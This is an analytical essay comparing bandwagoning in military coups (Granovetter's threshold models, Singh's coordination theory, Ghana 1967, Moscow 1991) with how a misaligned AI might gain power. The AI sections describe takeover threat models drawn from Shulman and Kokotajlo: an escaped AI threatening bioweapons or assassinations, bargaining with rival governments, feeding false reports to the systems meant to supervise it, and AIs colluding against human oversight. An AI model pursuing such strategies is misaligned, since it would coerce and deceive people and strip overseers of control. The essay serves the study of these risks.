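# Bandwagoning and all-or-nothing outcomes in struggles for power, from military coups to loss of control to AI

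## How side-switching can decide a struggle for power

A military coup is an attempt by soldiers or officials, usually a small group, to seize a government from inside the state. Most officers learn of the coup only once it has begun, and many then join whichever side they expect to win, so a small early lead can grow into complete victory within hours. If an AI system with aims its developers never intended began to gain power, people and institutions would similarly have to decide whether to resist it, wait, or go along. They might all end up on the same side, or they might split, leading to a long contest or a bargain.

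### One officer's choice

Take a colonel who commands a battalion some distance from the capital. One morning he hears that a group of generals has arrested the president. He can bring his battalion over to the generals or keep it loyal, and he has to choose before he knows who will win. Suppose the four possible results are worth this much to him (the figures are invented, to make the reasoning visible):

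| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He joins the coup | +10 | −30 |
| He stays loyal | −10 | 0 |

An officer who joins a coup is promoted if it succeeds and faces a court martial or worse if it fails. If he stays loyal to the president, he keeps his command if the president survives and loses it if the president falls.

If the coup wins with probability *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 30, and staying loyal is worth −10*p*. Joining is better when 50*p* > 30, or when *p* is above 60%. At even odds he should stay loyal (−5 against −10). At 70% he should join (−2 against −7), even though both numbers are negative and he would prefer that there had been no coup.

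The table leaves out the commander's opinion of the president because it hardly affects his choice. Even if he admires the president and badly wants him to survive, one distant battalion will hardly change who wins, so he can expect about the same loss or relief whichever side he takes. His opinion would matter if he commanded the tanks outside the palace, where his own choice might decide the outcome. Loyalty would also matter if breaking his oath pained him in itself. With that pain set at 10, he would need to be 80% confident that the coup would succeed before joining it, rather than 60%.

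Threats and promises also shift the colonel's threshold for joining, but only if he believes them. If the generals' threats raise the penalty for staying loyal to a fallen president from 10 to 40, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 37.5% chance of succeeding. If instead the government can raise the penalty for joining a failed coup to 90, he holds out until he puts that chance at about 82%.

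That leaves *p*, which depends mostly on the other colonels, who are making the same calculation about him. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his account of coups on that idea, as a review of his book in Good Authority explains.

Something similar happened in Niger in July 2023. On the 26th, soldiers of the presidential guard moved against President Mohamed Bazoum, and some military units opposed them. Janes (2023), the defence-intelligence publisher, took this opposition, together with the presence of army and air force men at the televised announcement of the coup, as a sign that the armed forces were probably splitting into factions. On the 27th the army command declared its support for the coup, saying it wanted to avoid "a deadly confrontation"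 (*Niger's army command declares support for military coup*, The Kathmandu Post, 2023). Commanders may say that whatever their motives, but the fear of soldiers shooting at each other is a real consideration that the colonel's table leaves out. Like the rest of the calculation, it favours joining the side that everyone else joins.

Bandwagoning means joining a side because it seems to be winning. An officer who holds back until he can see which side that is is a fence-sitter. The opposite of bandwagoning is balancing, which means joining the weaker side, or building up one's own strength, to stop the strongest from dominating. Both terms come from the study of alliances between states. If the colonel expects the generals to purge latecomers once they are secure, the reward in his table for joining a successful coup might fall from +10 to −20. Joining would then be worth 10*p* − 30, which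 is worse than −10*p* even if the coup is certain to succeed. However strong the generals look, he would resist them or at least stay out. A bandwagon therefore needs a likely winner whose followers expect to do better than the people who hold out.

### Granovetter's crowd

One colonel's calculation is not enough to predict what a whole army will do, because colonels differ. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled how such differences add up. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any either-or decision whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have already made the same choice, such as whether to strike, vote for a candidate or walk out of a dull lecture. Each person in the model has a threshold, the share of the group that must join before that person will. If each battalion that switches sides raises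 the colonel's estimate of *p*, his threshold is the share of battalions that must switch to bring that estimate past 60%.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people were the same.

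Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined after *t* rounds, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and joining stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone to join, with thresholds counted in people instead of shares: for every *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

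Granovetter also found a sudden jump without a gap at one exact number, using thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. He varied only the spread (the standard deviation). As the spread widened, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a spread of roughly 12.2.

Stepping his equation forward with spreads just below and just above that point shows how this happens. With a spread of 12, joining stalls at about 4% of the crowd. With a spread of 13, it slows but doesn't stop: about 16% have joined after eight rounds, 23% after nine, 45% after ten and 94% after eleven. Somebody watching the eighth round would have had little reason to expect that nearly everyone would join within three more. The crowd with a spread of 12 could also tip. If some accident brought 10% of it into the street, they would draw in slightly more people, and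 the growth would continue until nearly everyone had joined. The level beyond which joining feeds itself in this way is the tipping point, which for that crowd is near 9%.

Granovetter offered no empirical test of his model, and he showed that the complete sweep breaks down easily. When he let people give extra weight to their friends' behaviour, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually produced a single rioter. When he drew crowds of 100 at random from a large city with that same even mix of thresholds, about half produced one rioter or none, most often because nobody in the crowd had a threshold of 0. Unlike strangers in a square, officers have classmates, rivals and old commanders, and they are stationed in separate garrisons, so these complications apply to an army at least as much as his example of a complete sweep does.

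In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, however, people sometimes acted a little before or after their threshold was met, and could drop out again. This small amount of noise carried crowds across gaps between thresholds that would otherwise have stopped them, which made the final result easier to predict. It could even start a movement that had no instigator. These are simulations too, but they make it less likely that one missing person would save a government.

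Unlike people in a crowded square, officers during a coup mostly cannot see what the others are doing and must guess. They are more likely to guess alike if they have common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. A hundred officers may each have heard privately that the president is finished and still not act, because none can tell whether the others have heard. An announcement they all know the others are listening to can make the news common knowledge. (Game theorists call the harder case, in which each player gets a slightly different, imperfect signal, a global game.) Without an announcement, people may still converge on a focal point, an option each picks because he expects the others to pick it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea in 1960, asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in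 New York if they couldn't talk beforehand, and many chose noon at Grand Central station. In a coup, the focal point might be whichever side the chief of staff takes.

### Three meanings of "all-or-nothing"

People who call a coup all-or-nothing can mean that nearly everyone ends up on one side, that one side ends up with all the power, or that the coup ends quickly. Successful coups often have all three features, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others.

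Nearly everyone can end up on one side while power stays divided. After an ordinary election, almost every official accepts the winner, but the courts, the legislature and the provinces keep their powers. Similarly, when an army command joins the guardsmen who began a coup, the new ruler can have everyone's allegiance while the generals still command their own troops. Side-switching can also be slow. Granovetter's first crowd takes 100 rounds to fill, one person at a time. If each round lasts a season, as it might when a new practice spreads through a village, the process takes a generation.

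One side can take all the power with hardly anyone joining it. An occupying army may rule a country in which almost everyone hates it, provided it has weapons and the residents have none. A side can also take all the power gradually. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, open AI takeover from one in which threats and vulnerabilities accumulate until some trigger causes a loss of control. Even the slow version ends quickly, so an observer who noticed only the end would underestimate how much time there had been to respond.

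A struggle can also settle quickly without being total in either of the other senses. Granovetter considered a city where many crowds form at once from the same population. Small differences in who turns up matter so much that neighbouring crowds can end at opposite extremes. Garrisons may divide in the same way, each choosing a side within a day, with no waverers left, while the country as a whole is split between the two sides.

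### Who would have a side to take

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define a misaligned AI system as one that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Loss of control is the situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes. There is some evidence that this could happen, but it is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating is about the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event, and the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Any claim about who would side with whom is therefore conditional on a misaligned system beginning to gain power.

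Several groups would be in a position like the colonel's. Officials would decide whether to order a shutdown or wait for more information, and soldiers would decide whether to carry out the order. The firms that run the data centres would decide whether to cut the system off and lose business, perhaps while competitors kept it running. States would face the choice on the largest scale. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman lists bargaining with human factions as one way an AI could seek power. He thinks governments afraid of falling behind their rivals would give AI systems capabilities they would otherwise withhold. Such a government would be like an officer who would prefer that nobody joined the coup but fears being the last to join.

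Other AI systems might also take sides. Many safety plans rely on some AI systems to police others. Shulman worries that if all of them wanted a takeover and acted at the same moment, none would stop another. The AI systems would then face a coordination game like that of a colonel deciding whether to join a coup.

The comparison with a coup is weaker when people don't know that a struggle is under way. The colonel at least hears that a coup has begun. In a scenario Shulman describes, AI systems have already taken over the computers meant to supervise them, and the humans in charge keep receiving cheerful reports. Nobody is waiting to see which side will win, because nobody knows there is a contest. Thresholds, tipping points and similar ideas apply only to a struggle that enough people can see.

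### Why a total outcome leaves less room to recover

Whether allegiances would tip matters largely because it affects what could be done afterwards. Early writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as all-or-nothing, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), while later work treats it as a matter of degree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. Stix and colleagues also found that official definitions differ on whether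 control can be recovered. The International AI Safety Report describes a state with no clear path back, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

In a partial outcome, each side keeps some power and can still act. A government that still has its own troops, power stations and computers can cut off supplies, strike a bargain or shelter people who change their minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a firm may lose control of its own systems while the state can still cut the power to the firm's building.

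Granovetter's model suggests another reason, based on expectations, why a total outcome is harder to reverse than a partial one. He noted that if some rioters drop out, others may follow because their thresholds are no longer met. This reverse bandwagon is still possible after a partial outcome, since defectors have another side to join and others can see them join it. After a total outcome, the first person to defect does so alone, in full view of a winner who may have every means of punishing them.

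Partial outcomes are also dangerous. A divided world may fight a long and ruinous war, and a "bounded" outcome in the Apollo scheme can still involve enormous harm. A partial loss may also be an early stage of a total one. For Shulman, the decisive moment comes when humans can no longer stop an AI from taking further steps, which could happen well before it holds any territory or weapons. Uuk and colleagues likewise consider it much harder to recover from a system that actively resists correction than from one that is only unpredictable.

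Tipping can also work against the side that starts the struggle. The altered crowd, with its one rioter and 99 onlookers, resembles a coup that collapsed. An AI that moved early and openly might fail in the same way, with officials, firms and governments all joining the side that was clearly going to switch it off.

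## The view that coups are won by expectations more than by force

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the fullest case that expectations decide coups. He compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants in Ghanaian coups. He concluded that officers mostly join the side they think other officers will join. A weak or hated faction can therefore beat a strong one if it looks like the winner early enough.

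### Two fears

Singh thinks two fears drive officers during a coup. One is ending up on the losing side, which moved the colonel in the first section, and the other is a war inside the army. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a podcast interview, he says the Spanish Civil War haunts officers because it began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed. He says some officers explain that they preferred one side but backed the other when it was starting to win, because they did not want to drag the country into bloodshed.

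The second fear makes an officer's politics matter less. Singh models the officers' choice as a battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want different things but would both rather match than split. Suppose one colonel wants the generals to win and another wants the president to survive. In another invented set of figures, each gets 3 if both end up on the side he prefers, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split. The president's admirer will join the coup only if he thinks there is more than a 75% chance that his colleague will. The generals' admirer needs only 25%. Now suppose a split means their battalions will shoot at each other, and each man values that at −10. The thresholds become 54% and 46%. The colonels disagree about politics as much as before, but if each is equally confident that the other will join, they will now almost always make the same choice.

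Singh's interviews fit this view. Most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach's 2017 review of the book. They cited their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, which pushed them towards the side more likely to win.

### Making a fact

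If officers choose this way, plotters should spend their first hours persuading the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact". In a review of Singh's book, also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) explains that the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Those officers then join too, making the claim true.

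This is why the radio station matters. Plotters have always tried to seize it, but Singh pays more attention to what they say on air. He argues that a speech about corruption and the suffering of the people wastes the opportunity, because officers need to hear that the coup is over and that everybody who matters has accepted it. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, a 2016 radio interview, he adds that plotters should shut down the stations they aren't using and have a general read the statement himself, since people assume he would show his face only if he expected to win. The parliament building has no tactical value but is worth taking as a symbol. The phrase "the military has taken over" is also part of the bluff, because at that moment one faction of the military is usually still fighting another for control.

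The government can do the same in reverse, by showing that it still gives the orders.

### Battles and elections

Singh sets his account against two older ones. The first treats coups as battles, which the stronger and better organised force wins. The usual reference for this view is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968), a handbook for plotters that stresses secrecy, speed and good intelligence. Luttwak is closer to Singh than this suggests, since he advised taking bridges, airports and broadcasting stations partly to convince loyal troops that they could no longer stop the coup. Singh objects to the battle view because both sides in a coup want to run the country afterwards, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee when things turn against them.

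Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes Singh's claim that nothing in his evidence suggested that public hostility deters soldiers from trying to seize power. He was replying to Good Authority's reviewer, who had argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most people there rejected military rule. Singh gave Mali as a counterexample, and she conceded that she had been "totally wrong". Her argument was a version of the view that coups are like elections among people with guns, won by the side with more support for its cause.

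The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Battle | Election | Coordination game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpopular plotters | Win if they are strong enough | Usually lose | Win if officers expect them to |
| Plotters with few troops | Usually lose | Win if their cause is popular | Win if their bluff holds |
| Best-placed plotters | Whoever can bring the most firepower to the capital | Anyone with a popular cause, whatever their rank | Generals, then colonels and majors, then junior ranks |
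| Main use of the radio station | Cutting the government's communications | Arguing for the cause | Announcing that the coup is over |

The election view is more plausible in the common case of mass protests. Singh himself notes that the 2011 protests in Egypt and Tunisia succeeded partly because soldiers would not fire on the crowds and were willing to push the leader out. Public opinion mattered there, but it did so by changing what soldiers were prepared to do.

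### What the dataset shows

Singh defines a coup attempt as any explicit action by part of the military, police or security forces that is meant to overthrow the government. According to *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016), Singh counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over. By that rule, 238 of the 471 attempts succeeded, or about half. The measure does not record how many officers changed sides or how quickly, so it cannot show directly that bandwagons formed.

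Singh then sorts the attempts by where in the army they began. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) give his definitions in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who run the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted men, sergeants and officers up to the rank of captain lead coups from the bottom. Coups from the middle and bottom together account for 197 attempts. Coups from the top succeed most often and coups from the bottom least often.

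Singh's theory implies this order because each level has a different ability to shape what others expect. Generals can call a meeting and use the chain of command and old connections, so they can settle the outcome among a few people before most officers know anything has happened. A colonel can move his own battalion but has no authority over other colonels, so he must seize visible targets and hope that his equals and superiors conclude he will win. A sergeant can't order his own officers. He has to mutiny first and then persuade an army that would normally ignore him, and Singh finds that such attempts are more likely to end in bloodshed.

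Albrecht and colleagues, who rebuilt the list of coups for 1950 to 2017, also found that attempts by leading officers were much more likely to succeed than attempts from the lower ranks. *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports higher success rates when the central military leadership backs the plotters.

Singh's other main evidence from the dataset is that coups succeed more often in countries where earlier coups succeeded. He interprets this as an effect of expectations. An officer who remembers that the last coup succeeded thinks this one may too, and thinks his colleagues also remember it.

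### Accra, April 1967

A military council had ruled Ghana since overthrowing President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. In the early hours of 17 April 1967, about 120 men from an armoured reconnaissance unit, led by three lieutenants, drove to Accra from the town of Ho. The rest of the army, which numbered thousands, knew nothing about the operation.

The lieutenants' men attacked the seat of government and army positions in the city, and killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, one of the leaders of the previous year's coup. They also took the broadcasting station and announced on the radio that they had seized power. Any senior officer with a battalion could have crushed the attempt, but for some hours nobody did. Singh argues that senior officers held back because the broadcast created a "fog of coup", in which they could not tell who was behind the announcement or how many units had joined.

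The attempt failed the same day. Middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the lieutenants, and two of the three were later executed by firing squad.

The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz thinks this case counts against Singh. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that the plotters controlled the message and still lost as soon as they met loyal officers, and she finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory. Her objection is fair about how the attempt ended. The hours before are harder to explain on either rival view, since a handful of lieutenants with no popular movement behind them immobilised an army. The case suggests that a bluff can gain time for even a very weak side, but only until someone checks. Loyalty may have mattered because it gave a few officers a reason to check while the rest waited for news.

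### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet attempt is the harder test for a theory that generals have the best chance of success because, as Rabinowitz notes, all the high-level officers supported it. On the afternoon of Sunday 18 August, a delegation arrived at Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he approve a state of emergency. He refused, and they left him there under guard with his telephones cut off.

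At about six on Monday morning, state radio and television announced that Gorbachev was ill and that a committee had taken charge. Its eight members included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. That morning several thousand soldiers and several hundred tanks entered Moscow. So far the plotters had done much of what Singh would advise.

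They had not arrested Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest of the Soviet republics. He reached the Russian parliament building that morning, and around midday he climbed onto a tank outside and read a statement calling the committee's action a coup. At five in the afternoon the committee held a televised press conference at which the vice-president's hands visibly shook. That evening the state television news, which the plotters supposedly controlled, broadcast film of Yeltsin on the tank.

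On Tuesday tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament while the plotters prepared to storm it overnight. Meanwhile, according to Orbach, who follows Singh, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the committee was a group of decrepit old men whom soldiers were abandoning in large numbers. Much of this was untrue, but it reached the committee as well as the public, and the plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey. Early on Wednesday three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles near the parliament. The plotters called off the assault at the last moment. Later that morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and Gorbachev was back in the city by the early hours of Thursday.

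If coups were simply battles, the committee should have won, since it had far more force at every stage until it gave up. A defender of the battle view could reasonably reply that soldiers who won't obey aren't really on your side, so the plotters never had the force they seemed to have. But anyone who makes this reply concedes most of Singh's point, because whether a company commander would have obeyed an order to attack depended largely on what he thought other commanders would do.

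The election view explains this case better than Singh allows. Yeltsin had won a popular vote two months earlier, and storming the building through the crowd would have killed a great many civilians. Singh holds that demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup, but the effect of the crowd is hard to separate from the effect of the rumours, because a large crowd was itself a reason to doubt that soldiers would attack.

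### Measuring expectations apart from results

The theory explains nothing if the only evidence that a side looked like the winner is that it won. Singh's evidence partly has this problem. His interviewees described their choices years later, when they knew the outcome, and "I could see they were winning" is a more comfortable explanation than greed or conviction. His judgments of particular broadcasts have the same weakness. Rabinowitz mentions his account of Hugo Chávez's failed coup in Venezuela, which had widespread support but, according to Singh, sent a garbled message. After the 2016 attempt in Turkey, when soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and still lost, Singh criticized them for having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and for leaving another channel on the air. Both criticisms are plausible, but he made them knowing that the coups had failed. A stronger test would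 have people rate the broadcasts without knowing the results.

The statistics avoid this problem, because rank and past coups exist before the attempt begins. But Sutton objects that these are only stand-ins for expectations, and that other things could explain why they go with success. Rabinowitz doubts that earlier failures would put officers off a new plot with a respected leader, since officers could blame those failures on incompetent plotters. Past coups may also affect success in ways other than by raising expectations. The South African writer Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, argued that a country's first coup tends to lead to more by breaking the convention that government belongs to politicians and parties. She was writing about why coups recur, but an army that no longer respects that convention might also do less to defend the next government.

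Two later studies use different measures. In *Armed Forces and Airwaves* (2023), Eschenauer-Engler found that coups in dictatorships succeed less often where the government controls the media more tightly. Singh's theory predicts this if tight control makes it harder for plotters to get their message out. The degree of control is also fixed before anyone makes a broadcast. But these governments may also have better secret police. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the country's leader. This fits either account, since a captured leader can't command his troops and also looks beaten.

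The fact that coups spill little blood doesn't settle the matter either, although Singh emphasizes it. He says that strong plotters win quickly and almost silently, and that violence is a sign that the plotters are weak. But the battle view would also predict quiet coups if everybody can see who would win a fight, because the weaker side then has good reason to give up without one.

### Rank and firepower

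Generals command more soldiers than lieutenants do, so Sutton suggests that rank may be a proxy for hard power. Singh could answer that officers in the middle ranks have, on paper, the most direct control of fighting units, yet coups from the top succeed more often. But a general can often order those same units into the capital, sometimes without telling them why. His authority lets him move tanks as well as change what people expect, so the link between rank and success doesn't show which of the two made the coups succeed.

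Albrecht and colleagues show that rank is only a rough guide to position. They sort plotters by whether they belong to the political elite. Another dataset lists a general among the plotters in 49 of the coups they attribute to outsiders, and no general in 40 of the insider coups. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, but by 1954 he sat on the ruling council. Insiders do better on this measure too, which suggests that access and connections matter apart from rank. But insiders also tend to hold the top commands, so the comparison only narrows Sutton's objection.

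In *When Coups Win*, the economist Francesco Capozza reports that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower, which is stronger support for Singh. He also gives a reason to distrust all such comparisons. Plotters choose when to act, and they move as soon as their chances justify the risk, so a success rate partly measures how much risk they were willing to take. A plotter who stands to lose as much as he would gain should act once his chance of success reaches 50%, while one who stands to lose twice as much as he would gain should wait for 67%. If generals have more to lose than sergeants, their coups would succeed more often simply because generals wait for better odds.

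August 1991 at least rules out the idea that rank and firepower together are enough. The plotters had both.

### Beyond Ghana

Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks that this influences the whole theory. He also objects that starting the data in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. One of the seven Ghanaian cases, from 1975, is barely a coup. Rabinowitz points out that Ghana's ruler, Acheampong, was purging officers and centralising his own power, which dictators do routinely.

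Orbach tests Singh's theory on two cases from his own research. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. While nobody knew whether he was dead, many officers believed the plotters' assurances that the whole army was with them. Once the radio announced that he was alive, even supporters began to desert, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers would not act against a living Hitler. Ideology mattered here, but it seems to have worked mainly by changing what officers expected of each other, and Singh's theory could account for that.

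The Japanese case is harder to explain by expectations. In February 1936 junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for a few hours some undecided officers considered joining them. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered his generals to put the revolt down. Orbach argues that even the rebels' enthusiastic sympathisers could not defy a man they regarded as divine. Some presumably obeyed because they expected others to, but many probably felt bound to obey whatever others did, as an officer might feel bound by his oath.

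Anderson, a law professor, makes the similar but broader point that a country where bloodless coups are common needs a different explanation from one like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long democratic history. Singh's evidence is strongest for the first kind of country, where officers have seen coups before and know roughly how one goes.

An AI's attempt to gain power would resemble the second kind. Officials would have no earlier successes to make them expect this one to work, which by Singh's reasoning should make them slower to join. The fear of shooting at comrades would also be weaker, since a technician who cuts the power to a data centre isn't firing on his classmates. Without that fear, the two colonels' thresholds return to 25% and 75%, and their own preferences affect their decisions again. If the AI could threaten something as bad as a civil war, the thresholds would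 move back together.

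## The view that a rising AI would draw humans to its side

An AI would have no classmates or former commanders in any army, but Carl Shulman thinks it could still win people over. In his 2023 interview with Patel, he argued that an AI that had escaped its developers' control could threaten people who resisted it and pay those who helped. Human factions, each acting in its own interest, would then carry out much of the subjugation of humanity.

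The argument applies mainly to an AI that moves early. One that stayed hidden while people built an automated army could stop taking orders, and would need nobody to join it. Shulman argues that some systems might not wait, because a delay gives humans more time to find out and because an AI might expect a newer model to replace it. But an AI that acts early still runs on large data centres, which people can locate and destroy. It would have to deter attacks while somebody built it safer data centres.

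### Threats and offers

Shulman begins with biological weapons, because they depend more on scientific skill than on mines and factories. An AI able to kill most of the world's people would have the bargaining position of a nuclear power, and a government that discovered its plans would have to decide whether to destroy its servers and risk an attack. Patel objects that losing most of the population might still be better than losing power to the AI for good. Shulman answers that the choice would look less clear at the time, because the government would be weighing certain death now against the hope of catching up later, or of the AI keeping a promise to treat people well. He thinks the threat could deter many countermeasures but would not be enough for a takeover.

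A threat against everyone may prevent an attack, but it gives no single country a reason to change sides. Shulman also describes a selective version, in which the AI releases a disease it can already cure and treats only those who surrender. In the first section, the colonel lost nothing by staying loyal if the coup failed. Suppose instead that a selective threat meant he would lose 40 by staying loyal, whether the generals won or lost, and would still lose 30 by joining a failed coup. He would join even if he were sure the coup would fail, so his guess about the winner, which matters so much in Singh's theory, would not affect his decision.

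Shulman adds that an AI that had hacked enough phones and computers might know where individual leaders were and could threaten to have them killed. A president could then fear for his own life as well as for his country.

The offers would go first to countries that were behind in AI. Shulman names North Korea, China and Russia as governments that an escaped AI might approach if the United States and its allies were ahead. The AI would ask for workers, server farms and robot factories under its own control, and would supply advanced technology in return. He admits trust would be a problem, but some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check.

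### "Others may accept the deal"

Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman replied that a skilled negotiator would have plenty of arguments. The AI could say that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that treating its helpers well afterwards would require little sacrifice. It could also warn each government that refusing was pointless, because another one might accept.

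How well this warning works depends on how dangerous governments think the AI is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government values a world in which nobody deals with the AI at 0, one in which only its rival does at −10, and one in which both do at −8. If it thinks the AI is so dangerous that even having the technology to itself is worth −2, it will refuse to deal as long as it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to accept. An agreement that the likely customers trusted would then keep them all from dealing. But if it values having the technology to itself at +2, it will accept whatever it expects its rival to do, since 2 is better than 0 and −8 is better than −10. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up at −8, though both would have preferred that nobody dealt with the AI.

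Game theorists call the second case a prisoner's dilemma, and Shulman uses the term for the distrust between the great powers. His argument is therefore strongest if governments think they could use the AI without losing control of it, and weaker if they already fear losing control, because then they only need to reassure each other.

Shulman also thinks people who dislike the existing order could rally around an AI. Discontented groups often distrust each other too much to agree on a leader, and a powerful newcomer gives them an obvious choice.

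### A few strong allies

The AI might not need many of these groups. Shulman argues that the more it strengthens each ally, the fewer it needs. He says that in the two Iraq wars American forces destroyed their opponents at a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 in the initial fighting, largely because their weapons were accurate. An AI could quickly improve the aim of weapons an ally already owned. It might also find the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that other countries rely on to deter an attack. The ally would soon be too dangerous to attack, and it could then expand its factories safely.

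If he is right, the support of one well-placed country could be enough for the AI to win, even if most of the world opposed it. The AI would need only enough supporters to make its first allies safe.

Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a far better armed opponent. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from crushing the insurgents. An AI might ignore such limits, and it could also watch everyone, since billions of people carry phones with cameras and microphones. He concluded that a rebellion would fail once the AI controlled the territory.

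This claim assumes that the AI already controls the skies and that the government has surrendered, so it has little bearing on resistance before then. If people believed the claim in advance, some who were undecided might resist at once because they would get no second chance, while others might surrender early to be on good terms with the winner.

Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at about one in four or one in five, depending on the day, and did not think a takeover was the most likely result. He also thought that misaligned AI systems would have a harder task than any human plotters in one respect, because they would have to keep producing work that satisfied human graders while they conspired.

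### The conquistador comparison

Shulman's main historical support is the conquistadors, the Spanish adventurers who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. He credited the comparison to an OpenAI employee, almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had argued that a small force with modest advantages could quickly conquer a large part of the world. He warned that he was not a historian. His third case was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The three cases look like this in his account:

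| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Afonso, Indian Ocean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European soldiers | About 500 on landing | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Aim | The whole empire | The whole empire | Strategic ports |
| Local allies | Tlaxcala and other cities | Some Inca generals | Parties to local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil war before the conquest | No | Yes | No |
| Time taken | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 for full control | 1506–1513 |

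Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the rest of the explanation is the Europeans' diplomatic and strategic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests. They had a better sense of which promises they could break and which outrages people would tolerate.

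In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process" of persuading people to obey you. A conqueror offers a better focal point than the other claimants and beats them one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and beaten rivals may become allies too. Applied to AI, this suggests a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

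### Why Tlaxcala joined

Cortés anchored off the Gulf coast of Mexico on 22 April 1519 with 450 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. Kokotajlo estimates that in the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, which makes the Spaniards about 1% of the army or less. The count is uncertain, but the archaeologist David Carballo also puts the allies in the tens of thousands. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood".

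According to HistoryNet, besides fighting, the allies worked as porters and labourers and supplied food, and their support gave Cortés more authority when he negotiated with the emperor, Montezuma.

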